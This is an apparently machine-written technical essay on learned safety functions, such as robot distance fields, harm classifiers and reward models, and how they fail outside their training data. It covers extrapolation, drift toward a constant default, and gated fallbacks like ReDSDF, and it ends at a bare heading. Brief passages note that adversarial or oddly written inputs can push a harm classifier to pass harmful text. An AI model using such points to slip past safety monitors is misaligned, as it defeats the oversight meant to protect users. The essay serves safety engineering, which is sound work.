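# Learned safety constraints that fail gracefully outside their training data

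## Learned safety functions and what failing gracefully means

A learned safety function is a model used to decide whether an action, a state or a piece of text is acceptable. Engineers train one when the check they want is too slow to compute, such as how close a moving arm is to a person, or too vague to write down, such as whether a message asks for help with a crime. These models tend to be accurate on inputs that resemble their training data and can be badly wrong on others. Designers therefore often add a fallback for unfamiliar inputs, such as a simple formula, a cautious rule, a backup controller or a person.

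A controller that keeps a robot arm from hitting someone needs the distance from the person's hand to the nearest part of the arm, many times a second. It can get this from a signed distance field, a function that takes a point in space and returns its distance to an object's surface, negative for points inside the object. In *Representing Robot Geometry as Distance Fields*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learned such a field for a seven-jointed Franka arm. They fitted polynomials to each rigid segment separately, using training points from a cube around that segment, and the combined field was off by about 1.4 mm on average.

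One building block of Li and colleagues' more precise polynomials is the 23rd power of the point's position, measured in cube-widths. It never exceeds 1 inside the cube, but one cube-width past the far face it is above eight million. When the hand is outside the cube, they therefore move the point to the cube's boundary, take the learned distance there, and add the length of the move, rather than evaluating the polynomials outside the cube.

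Unfamiliar poses cause the same problem. A seven-jointed arm with only ten settings per joint has ten million poses, so no training set covers them closely. In the same tests, an earlier network that takes the joint angles as input was off by 23 mm on average, while one that learned each segment separately and used exact geometry for the joints was off by 1.5 mm.

### Scores, thresholds and unfamiliar inputs

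In general, a safety function gives a state a score, and a safety constraint requires that score to meet a threshold. *GPU-Accelerated Polygonal Signed Distance Functions for Real-Time Collision Avoidance* (Ga and Choi, 2026) uses the safety function h(x) = φ(x) − d_min, where φ(x) is the signed distance from a robot in state x to the nearest obstacle and d_min is the required clearance, 1 cm in the navigation tests. The controller looks for motions that keep h(x) ≥ 0.

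A harm classifier, which labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless, has this form too. It outputs a probability of harm, and the text passes if the probability is below a cut-off. A reward model fits the form slightly less well. Engineers train it on human preferences to score a language model's answers, and if they use it as a filter, they keep only the answers above some score. When they use it to train the language model, there is usually no fixed cut-off, but training pushes the language model towards whatever scores high, including answers unlike any that people rated.

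An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the model was trained on. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no agreed precise definition, and they distinguish two meanings of the term. One is a shift in the whole distribution, as when a delivery drone flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The other is the limit of a particular model's competence. A model can fail on a rare input even when the distribution hasn't shifted, because the training set had too few examples like it. A designer choosing where a fallback should take over cares mostly about competence, which is harder to measure than conditions such as the date or the weather.

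### Two errors at different prices

A collision model can miss a real collision or predict one that wouldn't happen. A missed collision breaks something or hurts someone, while a false alarm causes a needless stop or a longer path. Let C be the harm from a collision, S the harm from a needless stop, and p the model's probability of a collision. The robot should stop when p·C > (1 − p)·S, or equivalently when p > S/(S + C). If a collision is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever p exceeds 1%.

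How serious an error is also depends on what the model's output controls. *Learning-Accelerated Narrow-Phase Collision Detection via Check Ordering for Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two kinds of error as equally serious. This is acceptable because its network only helps to order the collision checks, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't change the final result. In *A neural signed configuration distance function for path planning of picking manipulators* (2025), the learned function itself determines whether there is a collision. The planner therefore doesn't need a conventional checker at run time, but an error in the sign directly affects the path.

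A low threshold helps only if the predicted probabilities are reliable. Sinha and colleagues point out that classification networks are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution inputs. If a model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a kind of collision absent from its training data, neither a 1% threshold nor a 50% one will flag it.

### What a held-out test leaves out

The standard way to test a learned model is to train it on part of the data and measure its error on the rest. This error estimates the model's average error over the distribution that produced the data. Regions with zero probability under that distribution don't affect the average, so the model's errors there can be arbitrarily large without changing the test result.

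Two papers on one collision model show how far this can mislead. Danielczuk, Mousavian and colleagues (2020), in *Object Rearrangement Using Learned Implicit Collision Functions*, trained a network called SceneCollisionNet on simulated tabletop scenes. It predicts from a single depth camera's view whether an object in a given position would hit anything. On a tabletop benchmark it was right 93.2% of the time, against 70.2% to 80.0% for methods that rebuild the surfaces geometrically from the same partial view. Murali, Mousavian and colleagues (2023), in *CabiNet*, then ran the trained network on five types of scene, from tabletops to cabinets. It scored 69.9%, against 74.1% to 80.0% for the three geometric methods in that comparison, on a test where guessing gets 50%. The two benchmarks differ, so the fall from 93% to 70% reflects several changes at once. The ranking within each benchmark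 is a fairer comparison, and the network went from above the geometric methods in the first to below them in the second.

Murali and colleagues also trained their own model on one scene type at a time and tested each version on all five scene types. The scores are average precision, where 1 means the model separates collisions from non-collisions perfectly.

| Training scenes | Score on the same scene type | Worst score on another type |
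|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 0.989 | 0.855 |
| Shelf | 0.985 | 0.924 |
| Cubby | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Drawers | 0.972 | 0.848 |
| Cabinet | 0.990 | 0.924 |

The tabletop model has the second-best score in the middle column but the worst average across the five types. Someone who saw only the middle column would have no reason to distrust it.

Distance fields have the same blind spot, which is easy to miss because the test sets contain points labelled "far". In *SAMP* (2025), which compares learned fields for a robot's geometry, the far points extend only 15 cm from the surface, so a good score doesn't show what the field returns at half a metre. *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (2026) explicitly defines an operating interval, the region in which accuracy matters. It reports that 99.9% of the collision-free regions it predicts are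 off by less than 0.061 radians, about 3.5 degrees of joint angle. This figure is useful for a planner that stays inside the interval.

Error averages usually don't show the direction of the error either. Li and colleagues report absolute errors, so their 1.4 mm could come from a field that places the hand slightly too near or too far.

### Three requirements

Nobody can test a model on every unfamiliar input, so the practical aim is for it to fail gracefully on them. To do so, its errors must be on the safe side, and the system must stay useful and change regime while harm can still be avoided.

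A distance estimate errs safely when it is too small. If the estimate is never too large, it is a one-sided bound, and a controller that trusts it may stop too early but won't drive into an obstacle because of it. A harm classifier errs safely when it flags something harmless, and a reward model when it scores too low. Learned models don't err in the safe direction by default. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied safety filters, which check a proposed action and replace it if it looks unsafe. Their filter relies on a learned simulator. When they used the simulator to predict a car driving into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot. A filter built on that prediction would rate the manoeuvre as safe.

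Safe errors are easy to get if usefulness doesn't matter, since a robot arm that never moves never hits anything. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Deep Signed Distance Fields for Reactive Motion Generation*, measured the trade-off between safety and usefulness in 1,000 simulated reaching tasks with a two-armed robot. They tested a controller that uses a common shortcut, approximating the robot's body with spheres. When tuned for caution, it had no collisions but finished only 38.3% of the tasks, fewer than a controller with no collision avoidance (44.8%, with 548 collisions). When tuned for the task, it finished 80.9% and collided 49 times. A cautious controller using their learned distance field also had no collisions and finished 73.2%. Seo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a block-pulling simulation, where one way of measuring uncertainty gave 20% failures and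 8% unfinished attempts, and another gave 18% and 28%. In most settings, though perhaps not all, reducing failures by two percentage points doesn't justify leaving 20 points more attempts unfinished.

A safety filter must also act early enough, which is often overlooked. The filters that Seo and colleagues study give each state a value that measures how close the system will come to failure from there on, even if it takes the best actions available. Once the true value is negative, no action can prevent the failure, so switching to a fallback then is too late. The time available can be short. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft taxiing with a vision network trained on clear mornings. Rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs. The network's position estimates degraded at once, and all 20 aircraft ran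 off the runway. For a model that screens text, the equivalent deadline is when the answer is sent or the command runs.

### The four parts of a hybrid

Hybrids that aim at these requirements vary a good deal in engineering, but the same four parts recur:

```
input --> learned function --> learned answer  --+
input --> fallback ----------> fallback answer --+--> gate --> answer used
input --> novelty score -----> unfamiliarity   --+
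```

The learned function is the trained model. The fallback is the formula, rule, controller or person that decides where the learned function isn't trusted. The novelty score is a number that estimates how unfamiliar the input is, and the gate turns that number into a weight for each answer. When both answers are scores, the whole thing fits in one line:

s(x) = (1 − w(x))·f(x) + w(x)·g(x)

Here f is the learned function, g is the fallback, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the novelty score. Some distance fields let w change smoothly. Others use a hard switch, where w is either 0 or 1, which is the only option when the fallback is an action such as braking or calling a supervisor.

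Li and colleagues' field is a simple example of this scheme. The polynomials are the learned function, and the sum of two distances is the fallback. The novelty score is whether the point lies outside the cube, with a hard switch to the fallback at the boundary. This works because the designers chose the cube and know exactly where their data ends. No one can define such a boundary for "clear morning" in the taxiing simulation, so Sinha and colleagues run an anomaly detector on the camera images. When it detects an anomaly, the system switches to a controller that never uses the network's estimates.

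A gate can itself make two kinds of mistake. It can leave an unfamiliar input with the learned function, or send a harmless, familiar one to the fallback. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless, familiar inputs sent to the fallback, and it needs to be low when the fallback has serious drawbacks.

### Analytic, conservative and correct fallbacks

Being analytic, being conservative and being correct are separate properties of a fallback. An analytic fallback is a formula with no learned parts, a conservative one errs towards caution, and a correct one gives the right answer. Descriptions of hybrids often call the fallback "analytic" or "simple" and leave the reader to infer that it is safe.

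Ga and Choi compute distance analytically, without training, and the result is exact for flat polygonal shapes. The polygons come from laser measurements, so the distance can't account for an obstacle the sensor missed. An exact distance also doesn't guarantee that the robot will make progress. In a narrow corridor, their robot stalled in 15 of 100 trials.

*Hölder Signed Distance* (Bartelt, Kaypak and colleagues, 2026) gives an analytic formula that is conservative but not exact. The true signed distance between two convex shapes is the largest gap between them over all viewing directions. The formula checks only a finite list of directions, taken from the shapes' faces and edges, so the maximum it finds can't exceed the true distance. It then smooths the result in a way that preserves its sign. The formula never shows a gap between overlapping shapes, but in rare cases near contact it shows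 an overlap that doesn't exist. This guarantee covers only the sign. The smoothed maximum of several positive numbers exceeds the largest of them, so a constraint that demands 5 cm of clearance would need a separate justification.

Other formulas are just as simple but overstate the distance, which is the dangerous direction. Outside the cube, Li and colleagues add the distance to the boundary and the distance from there to the arm. Suppose the boundary is 30 cm to the left of a point, and the nearest point on the arm is another 30 cm to the left and 40 cm down. The sum is 30 + 50 = 80 cm, but the straight-line distance is √(60² + 40²), about 72 cm. Because a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), this fallback can only overstate the distance, apart from errors in the learned part. For a hand 72 cm away and a required clearance of 10 cm, the extra 8 cm makes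 no difference, but such an error would matter if the cube fitted so tightly that its boundary lay within the required clearance. For faraway points, Liu and colleagues use the distance to the object's centre, which overstates the clearance by up to the object's radius.

*Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) encloses each segment of an arm in a box and measures the distance from the box's eight corners and centre to other boxes. The paper calls the result a conservative screening signal but acknowledges that these nine points could miss overlaps along an edge or a face. For example, they miss the overlap when two long bars cross away from their middles. The check is therefore analytic but not conservative by the definition used here.

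Actions, like formulas, can seem safe when they aren't. If a drone's vision fails above trees or a road, landing there is dangerous. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents a method in which the robot starts from general descriptions of fallbacks, such as landing on empty flat roofs, and finds specific places that match. The hazards at these places may be unrelated to what triggered the alarm. Sinha and colleagues also restrict normal flight, so that the drone only goes where it can still reach a safe landing spot.

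## What neural networks output far from their training data

A neural network returns an output even for inputs far from its training data, so a system without a designed fallback will use that output by default. Researchers have found that as inputs move away from the data, the output sometimes keeps rising or falling in a straight line and sometimes drifts towards a constant, which is roughly the best guess one could make without seeing the input. A safety function can fail dangerously either way, but the constant is easier to predict and design around.

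### Straight lines out of the data

Many networks consist of layers of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Its response is two straight pieces joined at a kink, and the response of a network of such units is made of many flat pieces joined at kinks. Training moves the kinks to where they reduce the error on the data. Kinks outside the data would not reduce this error, so the outermost pieces tend to continue unchanged.

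Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, measured how soon the outputs of trained ReLU networks become linear outside the training range. They fitted straight lines to the outputs there, along directions leading away from the origin, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. They also proved that for idealised two-layer networks of infinite width, the slope along any such direction settles to a constant.

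Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the example of a ReLU network trained on the curve x² between −3 and 3, which continues beyond 3 roughly as the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 20 it gives 111 instead of 400. They also tested networks using GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that is common in language models, and 14 of the 15 they checked diverged in both directions. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but a trained network contains units that flatten out on opposite sides.

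Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate well when the true function is linear and the training data cover all directions. Distance to an object is fairly easy to extrapolate, since moving a metre directly away adds a metre. But if the network has learned a slope of 1.05, it overstates the clearance by an extra 5 cm for every metre beyond the data, and ordinary training doesn't make the more cautious slope of 0.95 any more likely.

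Far from the training data, a ReLU classifier's scores change linearly with distance, which usually makes it very confident. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is its score minus the second's. If g starts at 0 and grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, it reaches 10 after 100 units, and the probability is 99.995%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that under a very mild condition the confidence of a ReLU classifier approaches 100% along almost every direction. The winning class depends on the slopes of the scores in the outermost linear region, and in a harm classifier it could well be "harmless".

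Hein and colleagues also point out that two common remedies don't work here. Dividing all scores by a fixed number before converting them to probabilities makes the probabilities less extreme, but this only delays the problem, because the highest score's lead keeps growing as inputs move farther from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the network's answers to these inputs have high confidence.

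The theorem needs inputs that can move arbitrarily far from the training data. It doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, and it's hard to see how it could directly apply to text, whose tokens come from a fixed list. Many current networks also contain layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that a single layer normalisation step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far away the input is. In their experiments on simple curves, the outputs of ordinary-sized networks with the step levelled off quickly, while the outputs of those without it continued in straight lines.

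A bounded output can still be overconfident. Even if the lead g can never exceed 10, the classifier can be 99.995% confident in the wrong class.

Designers can instead train a network to give a chosen default output far from its training data. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give all classes equal probability on noise images, which also lowered the classifiers' confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

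### Drift towards the best blind guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the second pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions became more alike and moved towards what the paper calls the optimal constant solution. This is the single answer that gives the lowest average training loss if the network must give the same answer to everything:

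c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss, the penalty that training minimises. The inputs don't appear in the formula, so a designer can calculate the constant before training.

| Loss | What the network predicts | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
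| Squared error | A number | The average training value |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A number and its uncertainty | The average and spread of all training values |

Kang and colleagues tested the idea with these three losses on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects the network knew from photographs, skin lesions from patients in another country, blurred faces and reviews by new users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small separate model to tell each test set from the training data. This model scores 0.5 if it can't distinguish the two and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Across the losses and types of network, the predictions came closer to the constant as this score rose.

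The networks trained with the third loss predicted more uncertainty on stranger inputs. This increase is consistent with a move towards the optimal constant, but not with outputs shrinking towards zero. Shrinking would explain only the classifiers' uncertainty, since a classifier is unsure when its scores are all near zero.

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Under the proposed mechanism, training makes the weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of features, the ones common in the training data. An unfamiliar input produces other combinations, so the product is smaller, and the signal shrinks further with each layer. If each of five layers passed on 70% of the usual signal, 17% would remain. The biases don't depend on the input, so they end up determining most of the output.

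Kang and colleagues checked each step in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. In the later layers, the signal was weaker for rotated or noisy images, and a smaller share of it lay in the directions to which the weights respond. They also calculated a network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant. The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and in networks with layer normalisation. Their theory is limited to a simplified kind of ReLU network, where the bias matches the constant only if the hardest training examples have the same mix of labels as the rest.

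The two patterns, divergence and a constant output, probably coexist because an input can be far from the data in two ways. In the theorems, the input grows in magnitude. Multiplying an image's values by 100, for example, preserves its pattern but magnifies every feature. Rotation or blur leaves the values in their usual range but destroys the patterns that the weights detect. A faulty sensor that reports a joint angle of 6,000 degrees produces the first kind of input, and an odd photograph is an example of the second. Rocha and colleagues make a related distinction, attributing divergence only to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They consider a constant output more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

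Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make the model fail. On altered digits, the predictions were further from the constant than on ordinary digits, and the signal was stronger in every layer. The second is a network that estimates age from faces. Adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, made the network predict higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. So an unfamiliar input can still contain plenty of what the network responds to. The adversarial exception is a particular problem for a safety function that people are trying to fool, because the attack removes the function's cautious default.

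### Turning the default into an abstention

If the constant is predictable, designers can choose a training task in which that constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues tried this with an image classification system that may abstain. The reward is +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their network is trained with squared error to predict the reward for each possible action, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

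The optimal constant is then the average reward of each action over the training data. With ten equally common classes, any particular label is right for one image in ten:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0. Once the network's outputs have reached their constant values, it predicts −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains without having to detect that the image is unfamiliar.

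On four of the datasets, the reward predictor and a standard classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and increasingly out-earned the standard classifier, which almost never abstained. Standard training teaches a classifier to choose the correct class, and "abstain" is never the correct class, so the classifier still picks a class even if its output drifts to 10% for each of ten classes.

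This comparison is a little unfair to ordinary classifiers, because the one in the test had no confidence threshold. With these rewards, answering with probability p of being right gains p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.8. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which applies the same rewards to systems that answer questions from a document collection, gives the general rule that if a mistake loses k times as much as a correct answer gains, a system should answer only when p is at least k/(k + 1). A classifier whose probabilities had drifted to 10% per class would also abstain under this rule. The best system in the comparison was a classifier with such a threshold, although Kang and colleagues had also adjusted its probabilities using the unfamiliar images, which a designer wouldn't normally have. The reward predictor came fairly close to its performance without using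 those images.

### Text and language models

The evidence that predictions drift toward a constant is weaker for text classifiers. Amazon reviews were the only text among the study's eight datasets, and to make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

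A larger test on text found the opposite. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa to tell machine-written text from human writing. They trained it on nine kinds of text, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews, tested it on a tenth, and repeated this for all ten. Of the 10,000 scores, 99.4% were below 0.05 or above 0.95, whereas drift to a constant would have clustered them around one middling value. Only 69% of these confident classifications were right, and the classifier labelled 60.4% of the human texts as machine-written with near certainty. A new topic may be too small a change to cause the drift, but monitors will constantly encounter new topics.

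Language models that generate answers show something like a default, though it can come from a different part of the training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took Llama 2 7B, which had already learned from a vast general corpus, and trained it further on question answering. On questions outside its knowledge, the model's predictions moved towards the answers given for unfamiliar questions in the later training. When those answers were half B and half C on a multiple-choice test, its predictions for new unfamiliar questions moved towards the same split, even though the answers to the familiar training questions were spread equally across all four letters.

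They could therefore change the default by relabelling only those examples. When they changed the unfamiliar training answers to "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. As a control, they trained another model on the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, and its answers didn't vary with familiarity. A designer who wants a model to abstain by default thus has to know which training examples are unfamiliar to it.

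Rewards had the same effect. With four options and rewards of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also earned −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. It increasingly abstained instead when abstaining earned 0.

Ordinary scoring of language models often wrongly makes guessing the default. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and penalising errors to match, for example by 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar rule to train and test models, but cautions that the rule only provides an incentive. A model that overestimates its chance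 of success will still answer when it shouldn't.

There is also a default in the basic task of predicting the next token, the word or word fragment that comes next. The optimal constant here is each token's frequency in the training corpus. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that a model's predictions come closer to these frequencies as it becomes less confident. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, located the effect in models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They write the probability of a token w as

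p(w) ∝ frequency(w)^λ × fit(w)

where fit(w) depends on the context and λ measures the reliance on raw frequency. In 200 Wikipedia passages λ was high at the start and fell as the context built up. It stayed high when they shuffled the words, and jumped back up where they spliced one article onto another. Larger models generally relied on frequency less.

This is good evidence that drift towards a blind guess persists in large models. It is weaker evidence about monitors, because a monitor judges a whole text rather than guessing the next word. A monitor that answers "safe" or "unsafe" could be more likely to output the more common word when the text provides little information, but that is speculation.

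### The default of a harm classifier

Suppose engineers train a harm classifier with cross-entropy on 10,000 texts, 2,000 of them harmful. The constant prediction that minimizes the training loss is a 20% probability of harm. If the classifier's output drifts to 20% on unfamiliar text and the threshold for blocking is 50%, the text passes. By choosing this training data and threshold, the engineers have also chosen to let unfamiliar text through, probably without discussing it.

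Now suppose a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. The rule for two errors of unequal severity then puts the threshold at 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, or about 0.01. The score of 0.2 is far above this, so the same classifier with the same drift now blocks the text.

The mix of labels matters as much as the threshold. If the engineers later add 390,000 harmless texts to reduce false alarms, only 0.5% of the training data will be harmful, and the constant will fall to 0.005.

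| Harmful share of training data | Score after full drift | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1/101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | passes | passes |
| 20% | 0.2 | passes | stopped |
| 60% | 0.6 | stopped | stopped |

Letting the text through at 0.5% is the right decision if unfamiliar text is harmful as rarely as the training data. Unfamiliar text may be harmful more often, since people who want to hide a harmful request have a reason to write strangely.

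The choice of loss also affects what a network outputs far from its training data. A distance network trained with squared error drifts to the average training distance, so if that is 40 cm and the required clearance is 10 cm, an unfamiliar pose looks safe. With a loss that penalises overestimates 19 times as heavily as underestimates, the network instead drifts to the distance that only 5% of the training examples fall below. This default is much more cautious, but the loss also lowers estimates on familiar poses.

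With a threshold as low as 1/101, the classifier also stops every familiar text to which it gives more than a 1% chance of harm, and this could include a lot of harmless text. A low threshold also doesn't help when the classifier is confidently wrong, as Shen and colleagues' detector was. Unfamiliar texts and familiar borderline cases can both score 0.2, which is one reason to compute a separate novelty score.

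## Distance fields that blend into a simple formula

For a distance field, the physical distance from the object can serve as the novelty score. Designers take most training points from near the surface, where precision matters, so a point far from the object is usually far from the training data too. The object's exact shape also matters less at that distance, so a simple formula may be good enough. Liu and colleagues used both facts to design ReDSDF, a distance field for robots that work close to people.

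### A learned field with a learned gate

ReDSDF takes a point x and the object's pose q, such as the joint angles of a person's body. It returns

d(x, q) = (1 − σ)·f(x, q) + σ·‖x − x_c‖

where f is a network's estimate of the distance to the surface and ‖x − x_c‖ is the distance to a fixed centre, such as the person's pelvis. The weight σ is the gate:

σ = sigmoid(α·(‖x − x_c‖ − ρ))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The network and the formula have equal weight at distance ρ from the centre, and α sets how sharply weight shifts from the network to the formula around that distance. If ρ is 1 m and α is 10 per metre, the formula's weight is 0.7% at 0.5 m from the centre, 50% at 1 m and 99.3% at 1.5 m.

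A small branch of the network computes ρ and α from the point and the pose, so the formula could take over closer to a person's back than in front of an outstretched arm. Liu and colleagues restrict ρ to between 0.5 and 1.5 and require α to be positive. They train everything together, with a loss that penalises errors in the blended distance and in the direction in which it grows. The loss also contains the term 0.02·ρ², which pushes ρ down so that the formula takes over as early as possible.

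This last term is large enough to affect training. With distances in metres, lowering ρ from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces the loss at a point by 0.02 × (2.25 − 0.25) = 0.04. A distance error of 20 cm adds 0.2² = 0.04 at a point of ordinary weight. Training can therefore favour an early switch even if it adds an error of almost 20 cm there, although f can offset part of the formula's error because the loss depends on the blend. Liu and colleagues consider the term most important where data are sparse. But it acts directly only at training points, so in regions with no data, ρ is whatever the network extrapolates.

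The gate mostly solves the problem of networks extrapolating linearly outside their training data. The weight on f, 1 − σ, shrinks exponentially with distance, while f grows at most linearly. With the values above, the weight at 3 m is about two billionths, so an error of a kilometre in f would change the blended distance by about two micrometres.

This blending can still fail, however, if α shrinks too quickly. α comes from the same ReLU features as f, through a function that keeps it positive but lets it approach zero. If the input to that function falls linearly outside the data, α shrinks exponentially, the product α·(‖x − x_c‖ − ρ) goes to zero, and σ approaches 0.5. Half of the output would then still come from the extrapolating network. Liu and colleagues' plots show no sign of this, but the design doesn't rule it out. A lower limit on α would help prevent it.

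### The formula applied to a thin bar

A thin bar 2 m long shows how the formula can be wrong. Its centre is its midpoint, and its bounding radius, the radius of the smallest sphere around that centre that contains the bar, is 1 m.

| Position of the point | True distance | Distance to centre | Distance to centre minus 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m from the centre, in line with the bar | 2 m | 3 m | 2 m |
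| 3 m from the centre, beside the bar | 3 m | 3 m | 2 m |
| 1.2 m from the centre, in line with the bar | 0.2 m | 1.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 1.2 m from the centre, beside the bar | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 0.2 m |

The formula in ReDSDF is exact for points beside the bar but overstates the distance by 1 m for points in line with it, however far away they are. Liu and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the point's distance from the centre is much larger than the bounding radius. At 100 m, the error would be only about 1%. But their gate switches between 0.5 and 1.5 m from the centre, and a person with an outstretched arm has a bounding radius of about a metre, so the formula is used well before the assumption holds.

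At 3 m, this probably does no harm. Their controller pushes the robot away from an obstacle only within a set reaction distance, and if that is 30 cm, the robot behaves the same whether the estimate is 2 m or 3 m. The third row is dangerous. If ρ were 0.5 m there and α were 10, the formula would have 99.9% of the weight, and the estimated clearance would be almost 1.2 m when the true clearance was 20 cm. Training points near the tip should make the gate switch to the formula only at about 1.5 m. That works only for shapes and poses like those in the data, and only for objects of suitable size. If an object's tip is more than 1.5 m from its centre, the formula always has more than half the weight at the tip.

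Subtracting the bounding radius r keeps the formula from overstating the distance. Every part of the object lies within r of the centre, so by the triangle inequality no part can be closer to the point than ‖x − x_c‖ − r. This lower bound is exact in line with the bar, but beside the bar it understates the distance by 1 m. If the formula applied close to the object, that error would keep a robot from working in a lot of free space. With the corrected formula, the blend of the two estimates can't overstate the distance as long as f doesn't either, which requires a network with a guaranteed bound.

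Smooth blending with the corrected formula creates its own problem, because the reported clearance can shrink as the robot moves away from an obstacle. Beside the bar, suppose f is exact, ρ is 1.5 m and α is 10. At distance D from the centre, the blended distance is then D − σ. It rises to 1.18 m at D = 1.29 m, then falls to 0.82 m at D = 1.71 m before rising again. Between those two points, a controller that follows the field to gain clearance would steer towards the bar if its reaction distance was long enough for it to respond there. The sigmoid's steepest slope is α/4, so the dip disappears if α is at most 4/r, which is 4 per metre for this bar.

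### Collisions in the ReDSDF tests

Liu and colleagues tested ReDSDF in two simulations. The first was the reaching test already mentioned, in which the two-armed robot had to avoid hitting itself and the sphere model was the baseline. In the second, the robot had to reach nine targets in a tight space while a simulated person repeated recorded movements and never moved out of the robot's way. According to the paper's text, the baseline in this test reacted only to the position of the person's hand.

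| Controller | Reaching: collisions per 1,000 | Reaching: tasks finished | Shared space: collisions per 1,000 | Shared space: mean targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 548 | 44.8% | 935 | 2.2 |
| Baseline, task-oriented | 49 | 80.9% | 171 | 6.4 |
| ReDSDF, task-oriented | 7 | 82.6% | 95 | 5.8 |
| Baseline, cautious | 0 | 38.3% | 86 | 4.4 |
| ReDSDF, cautious | 0 | 73.2% | 27 | 4.7 |

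In the reaching test, ReDSDF also did better with task-oriented settings, cutting collisions from 49 to 7 and finishing slightly more tasks. The cautious controllers had no collisions in 1,000 runs, but their true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The robot also moved far more smoothly with ReDSDF. With spheres, the nearest one can change abruptly, which changes the direction of the push and makes the arm jitter.

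The shared-space results are harder to interpret. The baseline accounts only for a hand and can't avoid an elbow or a head, so it is a weak comparison for ReDSDF. Even the cautious version collided in 27 of 1,000 runs, though a real person would usually move out of the way.

The tests also provide little evidence about the fallback. Both take place at arm's length, and whether there is a collision depends on the last few centimetres. At that range f should have most of the weight, so ReDSDF's advantage probably comes mainly from its more precise model of the body's shape.

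Liu and colleagues compared the fields themselves only by eye. They plotted ReDSDF next to two earlier learned fields, ECoMaNN and DeepSDF, for a table and a human figure. Far from the person, ECoMaNN's field was distorted along the hands, while ReDSDF's contours stayed regular. DeepSDF limits its output to a fixed range, which they count as a defect, but a cap is a fairly good default for safety because it makes large distances look smaller than they are. Liu and colleagues gave no error figures because they considered an accurate metric hard to compute. But the test objects were meshes, so they could presumably have calculated exact distances, slowly, for a sample of far points.

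### Two gates for a collision probability

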